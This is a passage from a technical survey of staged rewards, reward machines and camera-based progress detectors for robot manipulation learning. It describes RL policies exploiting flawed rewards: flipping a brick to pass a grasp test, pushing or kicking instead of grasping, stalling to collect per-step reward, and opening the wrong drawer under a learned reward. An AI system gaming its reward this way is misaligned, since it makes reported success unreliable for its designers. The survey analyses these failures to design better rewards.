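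Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential automatically. They treat the machine as a small task in which the agent can trigger any event at will, find the best value v(u) of each state, and use −v(u) as the potential. The minus sign has the awkward effect of rewarding failure in their example, where an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking decorations. With a discount factor of 0.9, breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns an extra 0.9 before the agent has the coffee, or 1.0 afterwards.

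This doesn't change the optimal policy, since an agent that waits forever receives the same extra reward spread over many steps, but it could mislead an agent early in training. In the experiments, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and CRM in grid worlds but didn't help in tasks with continuous states.

### Block stacking and kitting from camera images

Camacho and colleagues tested reward machines on manipulation in 2021, using a simulated arm and an overhead camera. Each action was a complete pick or place at a chosen pixel. The main tasks were stacking one red block on another, which takes two actions, and a kitting task, which takes six actions to put three coloured blocks in their assigned places.

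They built the machine for the kitting task from demonstrations and 15 hand-coded yes-or-no features, such as whether the red block was in the gripper. Each combination of feature values that appeared in a demonstration became a machine state, and an arrow joined any two that appeared in succession. The machine reads its state afresh from the current features, so it adds no expressive power. The question was whether it would help anyway, and they compared four agents to find out:

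| Agent | Receives the machine state | Receives shaped rewards | Result on the kitting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | no | no | much worse than the full method |
| Shaping only | no | yes | acceptable success after 10,000 training steps |
| Machine state only | yes | no | no good policy |
| Full method | yes | yes | good policy after 2,000 training steps |

Both parts mattered, and the full method needed a fifth of the training steps that shaping alone did. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, ranks the two agents the same way but gives different counts, 200 steps for the full method and 1,500 for shaping alone.

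The stacking task shows why the machine state helped. With two red blocks on the table the arm should pick one up, and with one on the table and one in the gripper it should place. The number of blocks is visible in the image, and the same kind of network easily learned to sort images by stage. Yet the agent with shaping alone hardly distinguished the two actions. These are its highest estimated values for each action, next to those of the full method:

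| Scene | Action | Correct value | Full method | Shaping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| Two blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| One on the table, one in the gripper | pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| One on the table, one in the gripper | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

The correct values follow from the shaping formula with a discount factor of 0.7. If the robot tries to place with an empty gripper, the machine stays two transitions from the goal, so the reward is 0.7 · 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. In both scenes the good action targets a red block, so the networks learned to score red pixels highly without learning when to pick or place.

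Camacho and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the blocks. The agent learned the task without the machine state when one block was larger than the other, or when the blocks changed colour as soon as the gripper held one. It still struggled without the machine state when the blocks were green and red and similar in size. The machine state therefore helped by making the stage obvious, although the agent's observations already contained that information.

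The experiments provide little evidence about grasping itself. Each action was a whole pick or place, so the agent never had to choose between squeezing, lifting and carrying, and the state machine never received a grasp test result that flickered between true and false. The full method didn't relabel experiences, so the gain came from the extra input and the shaping.

### Inferring the machine from demonstrations

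Those machines still relied on features that a person had coded. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, derived both the events and the machine from video of a simulated arm moving blocks. Their method has five steps:

1. A camera films successful demonstrations from the front.
2. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each frame into a list of numbers.
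3. A clustering algorithm finds groups of similar frames, on the assumption that demonstrations contain more frames of subgoals than of the movements between them.
4. Each cluster becomes a machine state, represented by its most typical frame. Its event is true when the current image is close enough to that frame.
5. The order of events in the demonstrations supplies the arrows.

The reward is Camacho and colleagues' shaping formula plus 1 for reaching the goal, and the agent learns one value function per machine state. The five tasks were stacking two or three blocks, placing two or three blocks at set positions, and building a three-block pyramid. Stacking needed one demonstration because only one order works, while positioning three blocks needed six, one for each possible order. The next section discusses whether to enforce an order, where machines with several routes are relevant.

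The method found the correct machine for all five tasks. Over ten training runs, agents using the inferred machine learned about as well as agents using a hand-built machine with exact block positions, with two exceptions. Agents using the hand-built machine earned higher rewards when stacking three blocks. Agents using the inferred machine had smaller placement errors when positioning three blocks, because two runs with the hand-built machine failed.

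Sometimes the blocks were in the right place but the image didn't match the typical frame closely enough. The machine then did not detect the event, and the agent could stall in the same machine state until the episode ended.

The inference was not fully automatic, because Baert and colleagues tuned the matching threshold and two clustering settings for each task. A scripted controller produced the demonstrations, although the paper also calls them human. A person who hesitated halfway could create a cluster that isn't a real stage, and a stage that passes quickly might leave too few frames to form a cluster.

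Successful demonstrations contain no drops. A machine built only from the transitions in them has no backward edges, so it stays in the stage it has reached if a block falls later. Camacho and colleagues' machine returns to an earlier state by itself, because its state is determined by the current features.

Foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, can also write the state machines, as in *ARM-FM* (2025). *ARM-FM* compares a success-only reward with the same reward plus the machine's reward on five Meta-World tasks, including pick-and-place and moving a puck between bins. The success-only reward gives no guidance before the task is complete, so the comparison can't show whether a machine is better than an ordinary staged reward.

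### Named events and fixed rewards

A reward machine reacts only to events that someone has named and a program can detect. If the labelling function for the cube task lacks an event for drops, the machine can't respond to a drop, however its states are arranged. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the separate list of events. Each arrow instead has a condition on the environment's state, such as a fingertip force above 0.5 newtons. The designer still has to choose the conditions, so the threshold problems of ordinary stage tests remain.

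The methods in the 2020 paper also assume that the detectors are always correct, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call unrealistic for many real problems. The section on camera images discusses misread events further.

A simple machine must also give the same rewards whenever the same sequence of events occurs. If a grasp bonus depends on a noisy force reading and varies between 0.9 and 1.1, two attempts with identical events could receive 0.97 and 1.04, and no simple machine can output both.

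Noisy rewards do little harm if the designer already has the machine, because Q-learning still converges with them. But algorithms that infer a machine from observed rewards either find no machine that fits or keep adding states to explain the noise.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a longer version of work from 2022, Corazza, Gavran and Neider let each transition output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. Two such machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies, so the inference algorithm only has to get the averages right. It requires the maximum size of the noise, which is 0.1 in the grasp example, and keeps its current machine as long as every observed reward is within that distance of the predicted average. When a reward falls outside that range, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages. If that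 fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits the conflicting attempts.

Corazza and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small non-robotic tasks, mining and farming, with ten runs each. The algorithm learned an optimal policy in both, while an inference method for ordinary machines ran out of time. A third method, which repeated each puzzling attempt and averaged its rewards, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where chance made it hard to repeat an attempt even five times. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

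## Enforcing the order of stages or allowing shortcuts

A reward machine can distinguish a cube that the arm carried into the bin from one that it pushed over the table's edge. The designer still has to decide whether to reward the push, which depends on why the reward included the skipped stages.

### Three kinds of skip

Some skips reach the real goal by a different route. Pushing the cube into the bin leaves out the grasp, the lift and the hover, but the cube still ends up where it should, which is enough if the purpose of the task is to clear the table.

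A stage test can also pass when the stage hasn't served its purpose. For example, the arm that Popov and colleagues trained flipped a Lego brick instead of grasping it. DeepMind (2020) says the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply to the LessWrong copy of that article, *Specification gaming the flip side of AI ingenuity*, adds that the reward was a fixed amount once that face was above 3 cm, so a flipped brick earned as much as a lifted one.

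A grasp that works for one stage can also be useless for the next. In *ADEPT* (2026), a robot hand already trained to move objects to given positions and orientations had to insert a peg into a hole. It sometimes gripped the peg from below, which worked for moving it into position. Insertion, however, requires a grip from above, with the peg's legs pointing down. Further training on insertion removed the grasps from below.

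Finally, a skipped step may not be visible in the end scene. In the drawer task from the previous section, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the item is inside.

To decide which skips to prevent, a designer can ask what has to be right: the outcome, the manner or the history. The cube task could have any of these requirements:

| What matters | Version of the cube task | What to test |
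|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The table has to be clear | Whether the cube is in the bin |
| Manner | The cube is fragile | How fast it is moving when it lands |
| History | The arm has to hold the cube up to a barcode scanner first | A record that the scan took place |

Requiring a grasp would be a poor substitute for the landing test, because it would rule out pushing the cube into the bin but allow a drop that lands just as hard. If the bin is 10 cm deep, a cube pushed over the edge hits the bin floor at about 1.4 metres a second, the same speed as a cube that the gripper carries to the bin and releases 10 cm above the floor.

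Enforcing the order of stages doesn't help with a faulty test either. The flipped brick passes the grasp test when a grasp is due, which unlocks any later reward that requires a grasp. The designer has to correct the test itself, for instance by making it also check for whatever the next stage needs from this one.

### How each reward treats a push

Suppose the gripper reaches the cube at step 40 in two attempts. In the first, it grasps the cube, lifts it by step 50 and arrives over the bin at step 70. It lets go at step 77, and the cube lands in the bin at step 80. In the second, it pushes the cube across the table and into the bin by step 60. The table gives the undiscounted reward from step 40 to step 200, assuming that each stage earns its ceiling and the cube's fall earns nothing.

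| Reward | Carry | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the stage rewards | 155 | 142 |
| Largest stage reward | 138 | 142 |
| Largest stage reward, with placing gated on an earlier grasp | 138 | 2 |
| Entry bonuses from a reward machine | 7 | 0 |

When the stage rewards are summed, pushing the object into the bin earns none of the grasp, lift and hover rewards, and 20 extra steps in the bin don't make up for them. This preference for carrying is an unintended effect of the same large sums that make hovering more rewarding than placing.

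If the reward is the maximum of the stage rewards, a placed cube earns 1.0 per step whether the robot lifted it or pushed it there, so pushing earns more in total because it is faster. Gating only the lift and hover rewards, as robosuite does in PickPlace, doesn't change this, because the robot can still earn the placement reward without lifting the cube.

To rule out the push, the designer also has to gate the place reward on a grasp indicator. The indicator must be latched, because a recomputed one turns off when the gripper releases the cube.

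A reward machine can handle the push in two ways. The machines in the previous section stay in the start state if the cube lands in the bin before a grasp, so the arm can still earn the full 7 by taking the cube out, lifting it and placing it properly. Alternatively, the designer can add an arrow from the start state to a terminal state with no reward, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do for an agent that walks into a decoration while fetching coffee.

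Rejecting the attempt makes sense when the violation is irreversible, as with a broken decoration. If the robot can still repair the mistake, staying in the current stage is better because it lets the agent practise the repair.

### Gating the guidance but not the success

A gate can steer the robot towards one method without ruling out others. ManiSkill's PickCube task rewards progress towards the goal only while the robot is grasping the cube, but on success it sets the whole reward to 5 without checking for a grasp. A robot that succeeds by pushing the cube therefore gets the same reward for success as one that carries it.

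Even when the stages are in the right order, a strict gate gives the agent no reason to start the next stage early, because that stage's reward is available only after the previous stage is complete. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* argues for letting the robot receive rewards from later stages during earlier ones, so that it learns to combine them, for example by moving towards the target while still lifting the object. In the cube example, a gate that withheld all reward for moving sideways until the cube reached its full height would encourage the robot to lift the cube straight up and then move it sideways, which is slower.

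A gate against unwanted side effects can also reject successful attempts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some successful attempts also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. If the reward dropped to zero whenever another drawer moved, those attempts would receive no reward. A designer could instead subtract a small penalty for moving the upper drawer, or ignore the movement if it doesn't matter.

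### Kicks and pushes that worked

Mu and colleagues left single-door cabinets out of their DrS tests because a robot can kick them open. They were concerned that agents readily learn the kick from a success-only reward, which would make these cabinets a poor test of a learned staged reward. They don't describe the kick itself as dangerous or wrong.

Pushing can emerge even in policies that started by imitating grasps. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot, and every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After further training with a reward for success alone, the policy pushed the can to the pot instead. Pushing also emerged in a task that required placing one object beside another. Pushing and grasping earned the same reward, so the policy could switch to the simpler method.

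A designer might allow shortcuts because they can be quicker to carry out and easier to learn. A robot that can push as well as grasp also has an alternative when an object is too wide for its gripper. Enforcing the planned route also assumes that the designer chose a good one.

However, a kicked door can swing into a person, and repeated impacts wear out the arm. A shortcut may also depend on a detail of the layout. The push in the cube example works only because the bin's rim is level with the tabletop. If the rim were 2 cm higher, the cube would stop against it, but carrying it would still work.

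The designer can use this dependence to discourage the push without forbidding it. Suppose the rim is raised in half of the training episodes, and a failed push leaves the gripper beside the cube for 160 steps, earning 0.1 per step. Under the maximum, always pushing earns (142 + 16)/2 = 79 on average, compared with 138 for always carrying. If the policy's observations include the rim's height, it may learn to push when the rim is low and carry when it is high, which is fine if only the outcome matters.

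Another option is to penalize the harm. Under the maximum, the push in the table above scores higher than the carry by less than 4. A one-off penalty of 4 for a hard landing would therefore make a carry with a gentle release the better choice, and the agent could still push a cube if it found a gentle way to do so.

Transfer to a real robot is a further reason for caution, since simulators only approximate friction and a cube may slide differently on a real table. But a designer can't count on hardware to weed out unwanted behaviour. Luo and colleagues trained some of their drawer policies with a learned reward that gave high scores to opening the wrong drawer. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition:

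| Training in simulation | Opened the requested drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Learned reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own measure of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The learned reward nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures on the real arm, even though the success rate also rose. Anyone looking only at the success rate would have thought training had gone well.

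Even without a shortcut, how a policy grasps an object can affect reliability. *ADEPT* compares policies trained on peg insertion from scratch with policies that first learned to handle many objects. The policies trained from scratch used grasps that worked for insertion, but some curled the fingers to their limit with only one finger wrapped around the peg. The other policies held the peg at more points, which made the grasp more stable. A reward based only on whether the peg is in the hole gives both kinds of grasp the same credit, unless the weaker one fails during training.

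### RoboLongR and the empty drawer

When a reward depends on earlier steps and comes from camera images, the scoring model must account for steps that are no longer visible. *RoboLongR* does this with a neural network that estimates progress from 0 to 1, based on the images so far and a written instruction. Its main example of a missed step is the empty drawer.

Successful demonstrations contain almost no examples of this mistake. RoboLongR therefore makes artificial ones by cutting demonstrations into segments and swapping two neighbouring segments. Frames before the swap keep their original progress scores, and all frames from the first misplaced one onwards get zero.

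In the first round of training, the target score is (t/T)², where t is the current frame and T is the length of the demonstration. If the three drawer steps take equally long, these are the target scores at the end of each third:

| Order of the video | After one third | After two thirds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, place, close | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Open, close, place | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

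The first round cuts demonstrations into equal parts. The second cuts them at sharp bends in the progress curve that the network now predicts. The resulting segments don't have to match steps a person would name.

To use the order of the stages, the network also needs a record of the earlier ones. One part of the network processes the last 100 frames, or ten seconds on the real robot. A recurrent memory, which the network updates during the attempt, carries information from further back. After the drawer has closed, this memory can therefore still hold evidence that the object went inside.

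The policy first learns from 20 demonstrations of its task and then improves through reinforcement learning, with the progress score as its reward at every step. Agents can still find behaviour that the network scores wrongly, so training flags any episode in which the task failed but the score exceeded 0.65 at some point. After three flagged episodes in a row on the same task, one training update pushes the scores for all three towards zero.

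The network learned from 1,760 demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 recordings of real robots. The test used 18 other simulated tasks. Nine had a strong physical order, such as the drawer task, and nine allowed more freedom, such as setting a table. The strongest competing method, ReWiND, learns what lost progress looks like from demonstrations that partly run backwards. These are the average success rates:

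| Test tasks | Imitation alone | ReWiND | Full RoboLongR method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly ordered | 8.2% | 23.6% | 37.8% |
| Weakly ordered | 7.4% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| All 18 | 7.8% | 22.6% | 31.8% |

The advantage over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on strongly ordered tasks and 4.2 on weakly ordered ones. This difference is consistent with sensitivity to order causing the advantage, though the two groups also require different movements. The component tests give more direct evidence, as average success fell to 24.3% without the reordered demonstrations, 28.4% without the correction and 28.9% without the recurrent memory.

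A separate test compared the scores for 180 correct demonstrations with those for reordered copies. The network gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, while ReWiND did so in 55%, which is close to guessing. Joining segments from two demonstrations in the correct order barely changed the score, so the network wasn't just reacting to cuts in the video. However, some of the test swaps resembled those in training, so the 90% may overstate how well the network would detect real robot mistakes.

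On four tasks with a real arm, the full method succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts and ReWiND in 10. On the drawer task alone, the full method succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and ReWiND in 2. Appearances could still affect the score. In a failed attempt at wiping a board, it rose somewhat near the end, when the board looked clean, but stayed below the score for a proper attempt.

*RoboLongR* acknowledges that its training method can penalise valid behaviour. If a demonstration shows a robot putting down a plate and then a fork, swapping the two segments still gives a valid way to set a table, but the target score after the swap is zero. The same rule can penalise a robot that closes a drawer too early and reopens it to finish the task after its camera shows that the drawer is empty. The correction is similarly flawed because it lowers the score for the whole failed episode, including any steps the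 robot did correctly.

The reward can also cause stalling. Success ends the episode without a bonus, so a robot that held a score of 0.8 for all 500 steps would collect a discounted total of almost 80, far more than it could get by finishing at once. The correction reduces the return from stalling when it happens repeatedly, but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Partial orders

Many tasks require some steps to come before others and leave the rest free. This kind of structure is a partial order. *RoboLongR* lists the requirements for each of its test tasks, including these three:

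| Task | Required order | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | Open, place, close | None |
| Put shoes in a box | Open the lid before placing either shoe | Which shoe goes first |
| Set the table | None | The order of all the items |

A designer can make a partial order too strict without noticing. For a pyramid with three blocks at the bottom, two in the middle and one on top, a natural rule is to finish each layer before starting the next, which allows 3! · 2! · 1! = 12 orders. But a middle block needs only the two blocks beneath it, so the robot can place it before the third bottom block. That makes 16 valid orders in total. The layer rule excludes four of them, and a fixed sequence excludes 15.

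Gates can express a partial order directly. The designer lists the prerequisites of each step and makes that step's reward depend only on them. The reward for a middle block, for example, would require the two blocks below it to be in place. Recomputed indicators, which check whether those blocks are in place now, are better here than latched ones, which would stay on even if a block later fell.

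### Reward machines that accept every plan

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, build machines that accept every order and every method their description of the task allows. Their main example is a grid world in which an agent builds a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. The construction works as follows:

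1. The designer describes each high-level action by what it requires and what it changes. The factory, for example, requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge.
2. A planning algorithm works backwards from the goal. For each unmet requirement it tries every action that could supply it, and it adds an ordering rule wherever one action could undo something another needs. The result is the set of all partial-order plans.
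3. The algorithm writes out every complete order that these plans permit and creates a machine state for each distinct way of beginning one, plus a goal state.
4. During training, the machine advances when an event continues at least one plan and otherwise stays where it is. The reward is 0 on reaching the goal and −1 on every other step.

The bridge task has two partial-order plans, one for each kind of bridge. The agent can collect each bridge's two materials in either order, which makes four complete orders and nine machine states. If it collects iron and then grass, the grass doesn't change the machine's state because no plan uses both. Collecting wood next moves the machine towards the iron bridge.

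Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from a single plan, because any behaviour that completes the single plan also completes the permissive machine. For the same reason, a machine built from one partial-order plan is at least as good as one that fixes a particular order of the plan's steps.

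The best policy under the permissive machine is also the fastest possible one, but only if the task description is adequate, meaning that a fastest solution must pass through the events of some plan in a permitted order. For example, if the designer forgets that grass can make a bridge, the machine can't include that route.

In the cube task too, if the designer lists only grasping, lifting and placing, with each required for the next, even a maximally permissive reward machine gives no credit for a push. To allow pushing, the designer has to add it as an action or leave grasping out of the requirements, because the algorithm can find every combination of the listed actions but can't determine whether the task needs a grasp.

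The experiments covered three tasks, with ten maps each: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each agent trained for ten million steps. Agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards on all three tasks, followed by those with one partial-order plan and those with one fixed sequence. But the permissive machine also slowed learning, especially when agents could choose between gold and a gem. It gives an agent more routes to explore before the agent can tell which is best.

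One map from the gold-or-gem task shows what a poor choice of plan can cost:

| Machine | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| Collect the gem | 60 |
| Collect gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| Collect gold by iron bridge | not finished after ten million training steps |

The agent did as well with the right single plan as with the permissive machine, but the designer would have had to know which plan suited that starting position. A similar problem arises in robotics when the best order for clearing a table depends on where the objects are.

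These were small grid worlds in which an agent moves one cell at a time, so they don't show how much slower learning would be on a robot arm. The machines can also become large. Setting a table with five items in a fixed sequence needs six states. If the items can be placed in any order, the construction above creates 207, because it distinguishes every order in which the agent could have placed the items so far. If only the set of placed items matters, a designer can merge those states into 32.

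In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest generating only a varied sample of plans, which would make the machine smaller but omit some good plans.

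## Detecting stages from camera images instead of simulator state

The gates and reward machines of the previous sections need a program that detects when a lid has opened or a cube has left the table. A simulator can report this exactly. A real robot has only its joint angles, a few cameras and perhaps a force sensor, so the program has to infer the stage from camera images. Laboratories can add motion trackers or touch sensors, but some stages have no obvious measurement. For example, it is hard to write a threshold for when a crumpled T-shirt counts as flat.

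A learned detector replaces the hand-written test with a neural network that predicts the current stage from recent images and often estimates how much of that stage is complete. The network usually learns from demonstrations in which a person operates the robot and an annotator marks where each stage begins and ends.

### Turning demonstrations into progress targets

Stage labels alone give no guidance within a stage. Labeling each frame with the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed gives a finer target, but these labels are inconsistent because people work at different speeds. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that the same flattened T-shirt can receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

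SARM, short for stage-aware reward modeling, fixes the label at each stage boundary instead. It calculates the average share of a demonstration that each stage takes, then labels a frame in stage k with

progress = P + α · τ

where P is the sum of the average shares of all earlier stages, α is the average share of stage k, and τ is the fraction of this stage's time that has passed in this demonstration. Suppose there are only two demonstrations of the cube task, one direct and one hesitant. At the moment of the grasp, the labels are:

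| Demonstration | Steps before the grasp | Total steps | Label from elapsed time | SARM's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Hesitant | 120 | 160 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The average share of reaching is (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625, so both grasps now have the same label. Within a stage, the label still rises with time, even if the hesitant operator keeps the gripper still for a second on the way to the cube.

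The annotators labeled 500 T-shirt-folding demonstrations with a coarse five-stage scheme and 200 others with a fine eight-stage scheme that splits the folding into separate movements. They discarded recordings with missing stages or serious mistakes, so the remaining data contains almost no failures.

### Predicting the stage, then the progress inside it

SARM computes its progress estimate in five steps:

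1. It takes the first frame of the attempt and eight more frames, one second apart, along with the robot's joint angles.
2. CLIP, a network already trained on ordinary images and captions, turns each frame into a list of numbers.
3. A stage network gives a probability for every stage, and SARM picks the most likely one.
4. A second network receives that stage and estimates what fraction of it is complete.
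5. The formula above combines the two into a number from 0 to 1.

In the coarse scheme, grabbing the shirt, moving it and flattening it take 35% of an average demonstration, folding takes 55%, and putting the shirt in a corner takes the last 10%. A half-folded shirt therefore scores 0.35 + 0.55 · 0.5 = 0.625. If the stage network mistakes this moment for the last stage, the score jumps to at least 0.90, however accurate the second network is.

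SARM works out the stage afresh each time, so it behaves like a recomputed indicator with about eight seconds of memory. Unlike RoboLongR, it has no recurrent memory of earlier steps.

Because the demonstrations contain few failures, training also borrows ReWiND's rewound video, adding up to four earlier frames in reverse order. To test the result, Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 36 attempts by a real robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. They then sorted the attempts into these groups from the progress curves alone:

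| Reward model | Attempts sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| SARM | 35 of 36 |
| SARM with randomly changed brightness | 32 |
| SARM trained only on the coarse annotations | 32 |
| SARM trained only on the fine annotations | 20 |
| SARM without rewound video | 30 |
| SARM with frames half a second apart | 27 |
| SARM with frames two seconds apart | 28 |
| ReWiND | 27 |

Leaving out the rewound video didn't increase the error on human demonstrations, where progress rarely reverses. It reduced accuracy only on the robot's own attempts, which the model scored too high. A detector's accuracy on demonstrations therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy during training. The two annotation schemes covered different recordings, and the fine annotations probably scored low because their demonstrations were fewer and less varied.

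An earlier method, REDS, detects stages by comparing video with text. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, give each stage a written instruction, such as reaching for a door handle. One network turns recent video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each instruction. REDS then selects the stage whose list is most similar to the video's. This lets people describe a new task in words, but similar instructions, such as "pick up the cube" and "lift the cube", can be hard to tell apart.

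In the T-shirt comparison, REDS's error on demonstrations was four times SARM's. Its result on the robot's attempts is unclear, because the published summary score corresponds to 21 correct out of 36, but the breakdown by group adds up to 27.

### SARM2: 21 movements and a null class

SARM needs new annotations and a new stage network for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces task-specific stages with action primitives, basic movements that recur across tasks. In an initial 200 hours of recordings covering 100 tasks, 21 primitives accounted for more than 90% of the time. The 66-hour training set contains three hours of each primitive, plus three hours of a null class for rare movements and resets.

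The 22 classes form eight groups. The published list names 19 of the primitives:

| Group | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Acquire | scoop, pull, pick or grab |
| Release | place, pour or dump |
| Translate | erase, zip or unzip, sweep, pass |
| Insert | install, insert |
| Shape clothes | hang, fold or flatten |
| Rotate | wrap, roll, tie or untie, rotate or turn |
| Force | clamp, press |
| Other | null class |

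The stage network takes the robot's joint state and six frames, one second apart, from each of three cameras. It outputs the type of movement but not how far the task has progressed. For example, a robot that clears ten plates from a table picks and places ten times, and every "place" gets the same label.

A second network therefore has to estimate progress. It receives the name of the task, the predicted primitive, the recent frames and the first frame of the attempt. It contains ten small expert networks and eight gates, one for each group of primitives. The predicted primitive selects a gate, and the gate picks two experts to make the estimate, so a wrong primitive can send the images to the wrong experts.

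The target for this estimate is −(T − t)/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the demonstration, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. This target depends on elapsed time, as the labels that SARM avoided did, so the two cube grasps in the earlier table would again have different targets, −0.50 and −0.25. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found this target easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length.

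The predicted primitive was correct in 85% of time steps across ten test tasks. Accuracy ranged from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella, and was 89% for putting plates into a bin, the task closest to the cube example. At that rate, about 21 of the 200 steps in a cube episode would have the wrong label.

Some of these errors do little harm because the second network also receives the images. Its mean squared error over all ten tasks was 0.020, compared with 0.026 with a single gate for all primitives, 0.034 without the stage network, and 0.036 for ReWiND. The 80% reduction over the strongest competitors claimed in the abstract is close to the result for the five more familiar tasks, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.006. Over all ten tasks, the error was 44% lower than ReWiND's.

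### What the rewards pay for

REDS learns a reward that follows the stage number. Training compares the two using the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. The distance is zero when they are perfectly correlated, so rewards of 10, 20 and 30 for three stages are as good as 1, 2 and 3. A second training term favours higher rewards for later frames of a demonstration, which makes the reward rise slightly within each stage. The agent receives this reward at every step, so it can still stall in a late stage if success ends the episode.

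SARM's main use is to choose which demonstrations to imitate. It measures how much the progress score rises over each stretch of 25 actions. A rise above 0.01 gives the stretch full weight in training, a smaller rise gives it partial weight, and a fall gives it none. A recording of an operator holding the shirt motionless therefore has little influence.

With 200 hours of mixed-quality recordings, this weighting raised success at folding a T-shirt from 1 in 12 attempts to 10 in 12 when the shirt started flattened, and from 0 to 8 in 12 when it started crumpled. Weights based on ReWiND's scores gave 6 successes in 12 for the flattened shirt and 3 in 12 for the crumpled one. Chen, Yu and colleagues also used SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning in a simulated cube-picking task. They report that this improved on further imitation, though each evaluation had only ten attempts.

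SARM2's reward trains a small network that corrects the actions of a vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns images and a written instruction into movements. The training also uses a separate success signal at the end of an attempt. There is no published formula for turning the progress estimate into a per-step reward. However, human annotators gave zero reward to stretches where the robot was only adjusting its position, which suggests the reward is based on gains in progress.

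These are the numbers of successful attempts on a real two-armed robot:

| Training | Fold flat shorts | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| SARM2 reward, demonstrations only | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Then three rounds of practice, success-only reward | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Then three rounds of practice, Robometer reward | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
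| Then three rounds of practice, SARM2 reward | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues adapted Robometer, a general-purpose reward model about 20 times as large, to these tasks. The crumpled shorts remained difficult partly because SARM2 couldn't reliably detect whether each tug had made the cloth flatter, so the reward stayed constant or became noisy.

### Keeping the simulator for the reward

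A policy that works from images can still learn from a reward based on simulator state if it trains in a simulator. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes vision-language-action models this way, using rules based on exact positions to divide a pick-and-place attempt into reach, grasp, transport and place. For example, transport begins when the held object has risen above a small height.

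In the reinforcement learning phase, the agent receives the task reward plus potential-based shaping. The potential in each stage is

Φ = σ(1 − d/D)

where d is the remaining distance in that stage, D is a typical distance for it, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the end of the grasp, d is close to zero and the potential is about 0.73. At the start of transport, the object still has nearly the whole way to go, so d is about equal to D and the potential drops to 0.50. With the discount factor of 0.99, entering the new stage costs the agent about 0.24.

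This doesn't change the best policy, but an agent that has just learned to lift the object gets a penalty for it. Adding the stage number to the potential would turn the drop into a gain.

Despite this, the method averaged 93.4% success on four ManiSkill tasks, compared with 70.5% for RL4VLA, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Most of the gain came from stacking cubes, where success rose from 64.0% to 92.7%, and standing a peg upright, where it rose from 32.0% to 89.7%. Removing the shaping from the last stage of either task reduced success by more than 20 percentage points, while removing it from the reach or grasp stage reduced success less.

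Xu, Zhai and colleagues also use the stages to learn from recorded attempts. Their method compares a good and a bad attempt stage by stage, and compares them on a given stage only if both completed the previous one. A failed placement then doesn't count against the grasp before it.

### One false alarm and a latch

Suppose a camera-based grasp detector gives a false alarm in 0.5% of steps, and the arm never touches the cube. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

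1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A detector that is right 99.5% of the time therefore sets a latched grasp indicator wrongly in 63% of episodes. A recomputed indicator flickers on for an average of one step per episode and then turns off again. The cost depends on how the reward uses the indicator:

| Reward for a grasp | Average unearned reward, recomputed | Average unearned reward, latched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 per step | 0.35 | 25.9 |
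| Entry bonus of 1 | about 1.0 | 0.63 |

With per-step rewards, latching makes the reward error 74 times as large, because the latch stays on for an average of 74 steps. Latching helps slightly with entry bonuses, since later false alarms add no reward.

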